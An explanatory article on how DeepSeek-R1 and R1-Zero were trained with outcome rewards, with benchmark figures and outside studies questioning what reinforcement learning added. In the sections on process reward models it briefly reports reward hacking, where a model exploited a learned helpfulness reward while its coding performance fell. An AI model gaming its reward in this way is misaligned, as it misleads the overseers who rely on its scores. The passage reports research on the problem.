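The January 2026 revision of *DeepSeek-R1* credits Wang and Daya Guo with jointly demonstrating that rewarding outcomes leads language models to develop long chains of thought. It gives them equal credit for R1-Zero and states that their work "laid the foundation for R1". Wang, Ruoyu Zhang, Runxin Xu and Yu Wu led the work on data, rewards and evaluation for reasoning tasks outside mathematics and programming, and for general tasks.

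The statement doesn't explain how Wang and Guo divided the work on R1-Zero. It credits others with building the training system, and names Guo, Zhibin Gou and Ruoyu Zhang, but not Wang, as overseeing the final phase of training.

### The R1-Zero run

At each training step, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions, for a total of about 5.3 million answers over 10,400 steps. Its only instructions were to reason first, then answer, and to mark the two parts. The reward gave equal weight to a correct result and to following this format, and did not depend on the quality of the reasoning.

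*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), an outside study of the model, described the sources of the training data as unknown. The revised R1 paper lists fewer than 90,000 reasoning questions, covering mathematics, programming, science and logic, all with answers that a program can check. But it also describes R1-Zero's 10,400 training steps as 1.6 passes through the data, which would require about 208,000 questions, so R1-Zero may have used a larger set than the one listed.

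The team tracked R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for high school students. It rose from 15.6% to 77.9% with one answer per problem, and majority voting over 16 answers raised it to 86.7%. DeepSeek-V3, the chat model built on the same base, scored 39.2%. On the hardest of the five levels of MATH problems, R1-Zero's accuracy rose from about 55% to 90%.

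The run took about 198 hours on 512 H800 chips. The team puts the cost at $202,000, assuming a rental price of $2 per chip per hour. That figure doesn't include the cost of training DeepSeek-V3-Base.

### The "aha moment"

R1-Zero's answers grew longer during training, and the model increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches. The team's best-known example comes from an unfinished version of the model. While solving an equation with nested square roots, it stopped partway through its algebra, wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here", and started again from the beginning. The team calls this change in behaviour an "aha moment" and also measured it by counting words.

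Three people chose ten words that suggest reflection, such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify". The model used these words five to seven times as often by the end of training as at the start. Part of that increase could come from longer answers, since the team reports a count and not a rate per thousand words. "Wait" was almost absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more common after step 8,000.

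At step 8,200, the team doubled the maximum answer length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and both accuracy and answer length jumped. The extra room may therefore have contributed to the late rise in the use of "wait", although the paper doesn't test this.

### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one chain of thought. It was also poor at tasks outside its training, such as writing and following detailed instructions. The team built R1 in four stages:

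1. It fine-tuned DeepSeek-V3-Base on thousands of examples. Most began as correct R1-Zero answers, which people and DeepSeek-V3 rewrote in a more natural style.
2. It applied reinforcement learning again, with an added reward for keeping to one language.
3. It fine-tuned the base model on about 800,000 examples, roughly 600,000 of them reasoning problems with answers from the second-stage model.
4. It ran 1,700 more steps of reinforcement learning on both reasoning and general tasks.

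The table gives percentages for R1-Zero and for the model after each stage. IF-Eval tests whether a model follows precise instructions, and AlpacaEval 2.0 measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers to those of a reference model.

| Model | AIME 2024 | IF-Eval | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9 | 46.6 | 24.7 |
| After stage 1 | 59.0 | 71.7 | 50.1 |
| After stage 2 | 74.0 | 72.0 | 55.8 |
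| After stage 3 | 78.1 | 78.1 | 62.1 |
| R1 (after stage 4) | 79.8 | 83.3 | 87.6 |

The first stage made the model easier to use but much worse at mathematics, and recovering the loss took two more stages. R1 ended only two points above R1-Zero on the AIME and did worse on a Chinese mathematics olympiad, scoring 78.8% against R1-Zero's 88.1%. R1-Zero therefore already had most of the mathematical ability, and the later stages mostly added usability.

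R1's training used reward models for general tasks, where no program can check the answer. To train the one for helpfulness, the team had DeepSeek-V3 compare each pair of answers four times, with their order randomized each time to offset position bias. The team averaged the four results and kept only the 66,000 pairs with a clear difference.

This method resembles the corrections in Wang's 2023 study of AI judges but is less strict, because that study ran every comparison in both orders. If each of the four orders is set by an independent coin toss, one pair in eight gets the same order all four times. *DeepSeek-R1* doesn't cite the 2023 study, so the resemblance isn't evidence that one led to the other.

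### Why R1 has no process reward model

Wang had developed a process reward model in Math-Shepherd, and DeepSeekMath had used step scores with GRPO. R1-Zero used no learned reward model, either for steps or for whole answers. *DeepSeek-R1* explains that the team had seen models exploit learned rewards during large-scale training, and that retraining the reward model in response would have taken more computing power and complicated the process.

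The paper's section on unsuccessful attempts cites Math-Shepherd among the earlier work and gives further reasons for rejecting step scores. In general reasoning, steps are hard to define and hard to judge as correct or incorrect. Automatic labels may not be good enough, and human labels are too slow to produce at scale. The team still considers process reward models good at choosing among finished answers and guiding a search, which is close to what Math-Shepherd did best. But in the team's own training, the benefit was too small to justify the extra computing.

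The team gives no measurements for the process reward models it tried. Its only graph of reward hacking shows the reward from the helpfulness model used for R1 rising while performance on programming problems fell. This is good evidence that a learned reward can mislead long training, but it doesn't show how badly process reward models would have done. The team limited the risk in R1 by using preference rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 training steps.

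The paper also makes an argument against PPO's second network that applies to Math-Shepherd. A model writing a long chain of thought often revises or contradicts what it wrote earlier, so the final result is hard to predict from a partial answer. Math-Shepherd's score is such a prediction. The score worked on short solutions to school and competition problems, where an early mistake usually stayed in the answer.

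The change was also smaller than it looks. Math-Shepherd's labels came from checking final answers against known ones, and R1-Zero used the same check directly as a reward, without training a model to predict the result. This removed the reward model, which was the easiest part to exploit. But a right answer reached through faulty reasoning again earned full reward, which was the weakness Math-Shepherd was meant to fix.

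### What reinforcement learning added

The R1 team says R1-Zero developed its reasoning strategies by itself during training. Two studies from 2025 question how much of this was new.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning. They gave each model many tries at each problem and counted the problem as solved if any try was right. For example, a model that solves a problem in 2% of its tries has about a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 128 tries.

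The trained models did better with one try, but the original models overtook them as the number of tries grew. With 128 tries on Minerva, a set of mathematics and science problems, an original 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9% more problems than its trained version. In another experiment, training raised single-try accuracy on the training questions from 26.1% to 42.5%, but the share solved within 256 tries fell. Yue and colleagues conclude that training made models more likely to find solutions they could already produce, and less likely to find some others. DeepSeekMath had reached a similar conclusion from a single model.

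Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the result. The researchers read the base model's solutions to the hardest GSM8K problems it had solved and found at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 problems. The same pattern appeared in programming, where guessing an answer that passes every test is nearly impossible.

The objection is weaker when applied to Wang's work because R1-Zero wasn't among the models tested. Most of the mathematics models had 7 billion to 32 billion parameters and were trained on GSM8K and MATH, a much narrower set of questions. The researchers leave open whether longer or larger training would change the result. R1 solved 90.0% of the AIME problems at least once in 64 tries, but the R1 team doesn't give the DeepSeek-V3-Base figure that would settle the question for R1.

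The second study, *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), gave DeepSeek-V3-Base 500 MATH questions with R1-Zero's prompt. The base model already produced a fair number of reflective passages, with phrases such as "Aha!" and "Wait, I'm overthinking". R1-Zero produced them more often, but its answers containing them weren't necessarily more accurate. The "aha moment" is therefore weak evidence of a new ability, since training may have made an existing behavior more common.

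Liu and colleagues also argue that GRPO's division by length can itself lengthen answers, because it softens the penalty on long wrong ones. In their tests on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, answers kept growing under GRPO after the reward had begun to level off. Their method, Dr. GRPO, stopped this and made wrong answers much shorter. Answers still grew along with the reward at first, so the bias doesn't account for all of the growth. It is also uncertain whether the bias affected R1-Zero, whose published formula omits the division.

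They also warn that if a prompt lowers a model's starting score, training can appear to create abilities that it only restores. One Qwen mathematics model averaged 38.2% on five tests when given only the question and 0.0% with R1-Zero's prompt. This is less of a concern for R1-Zero, because the same prompt made DeepSeek's models more likely to answer the question.

The R1 team acknowledges that the data for DeepSeek-V3-Base contained a lot of mathematics and code, as well as web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models. The team believes this data allowed the base model to produce plausible solutions, and reinforcement learning could then strengthen the good ones. To test whether exposure to a reasoning model's answers was necessary, the team trained Qwen2-Math-7B, which was released before OpenAI's first reasoning model. After training, it scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9%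 for the version that Qwen's developers had tuned to follow instructions. It evidently didn't need to copy another reasoning model, but it had already learned from a lot of mathematics.

The dispute has continued. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning with a curriculum, a planned order of training problems, can take a model beyond the abilities of its base model.

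On the present evidence, the base model already had many of the abilities R1-Zero uses to reason, including some reflection, so it is too strong to say that R1-Zero learned to reason from nothing. But the rise in first-try accuracy from 15.6% to 77.9% is still a large gain, because a person who asks one question gets one answer, and 128 tries are of little use without a way to tell which is right. The finding credited to Wang and Guo, that outcome rewards bring out long chains of thought, doesn't depend on whether the base model could already produce them.

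The choice of algorithm seems to have mattered less. Yue and colleagues found only small differences among six algorithms, including GRPO and PPO. When the R1 team compared those two on MATH, PPO did much worse with a common default setting but came close to GRPO after tuning. The main reasons to use GRPO were therefore still its lower computing requirements and ease of use.

### The return to learned scoring

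R1-Zero's approach works only where a program can check the answer. In April 2025, three months after R1's release, Wang returned to training models to score answers with *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, which addresses questions where this is not possible.

Liu and colleagues' reward model, DeepSeek-GRM, writes out its judgement. For each question, it drafts principles for a good answer, critiques the answers against them, and scores each from 1 to 10. They trained it partly with the method behind R1-Zero, GRPO with a fixed reward rule. When there were several answers, the model received a reward of 1 if it gave the best one the highest score and −1 otherwise.

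Because the model writes a new judgement each time, it can judge the same answers repeatedly and add up the scores. The researchers shuffled the answers before each judgement to avoid position bias. They then used a second model, which outputs only a score, to discard the less reliable half of the judgements. The 27-billion-parameter version averaged 67.9% on four sets of tests with one sampled judgement, 71.0% with 32, and 72.8% when the second model filtered those 32. GPT-4o scored 71.3%.

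DeepSeek-GRM did worse on questions with definite right answers, choosing the correct response 59.8% of the time, against 66.7% for a conventional reward model built on the same base. Its accuracy rose to 91.6% when it was given a reference answer, which helps explain why R1-Zero relied on known answers wherever possible. The model is also slow, a drawback for reinforcement learning. The researchers tested it as a judge and left its use in training other models to future work. They suggested it could also score individual steps, but barely explored this.

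The R1 team also left mathematical proofs out of its training questions because it is difficult to determine whether a proof is correct. In November 2025, DeepSeek released DeepSeekMath-V2, which grades proofs. Like the earlier Math-Shepherd, it evaluates the reasoning behind an answer, but Wang is not one of its authors.
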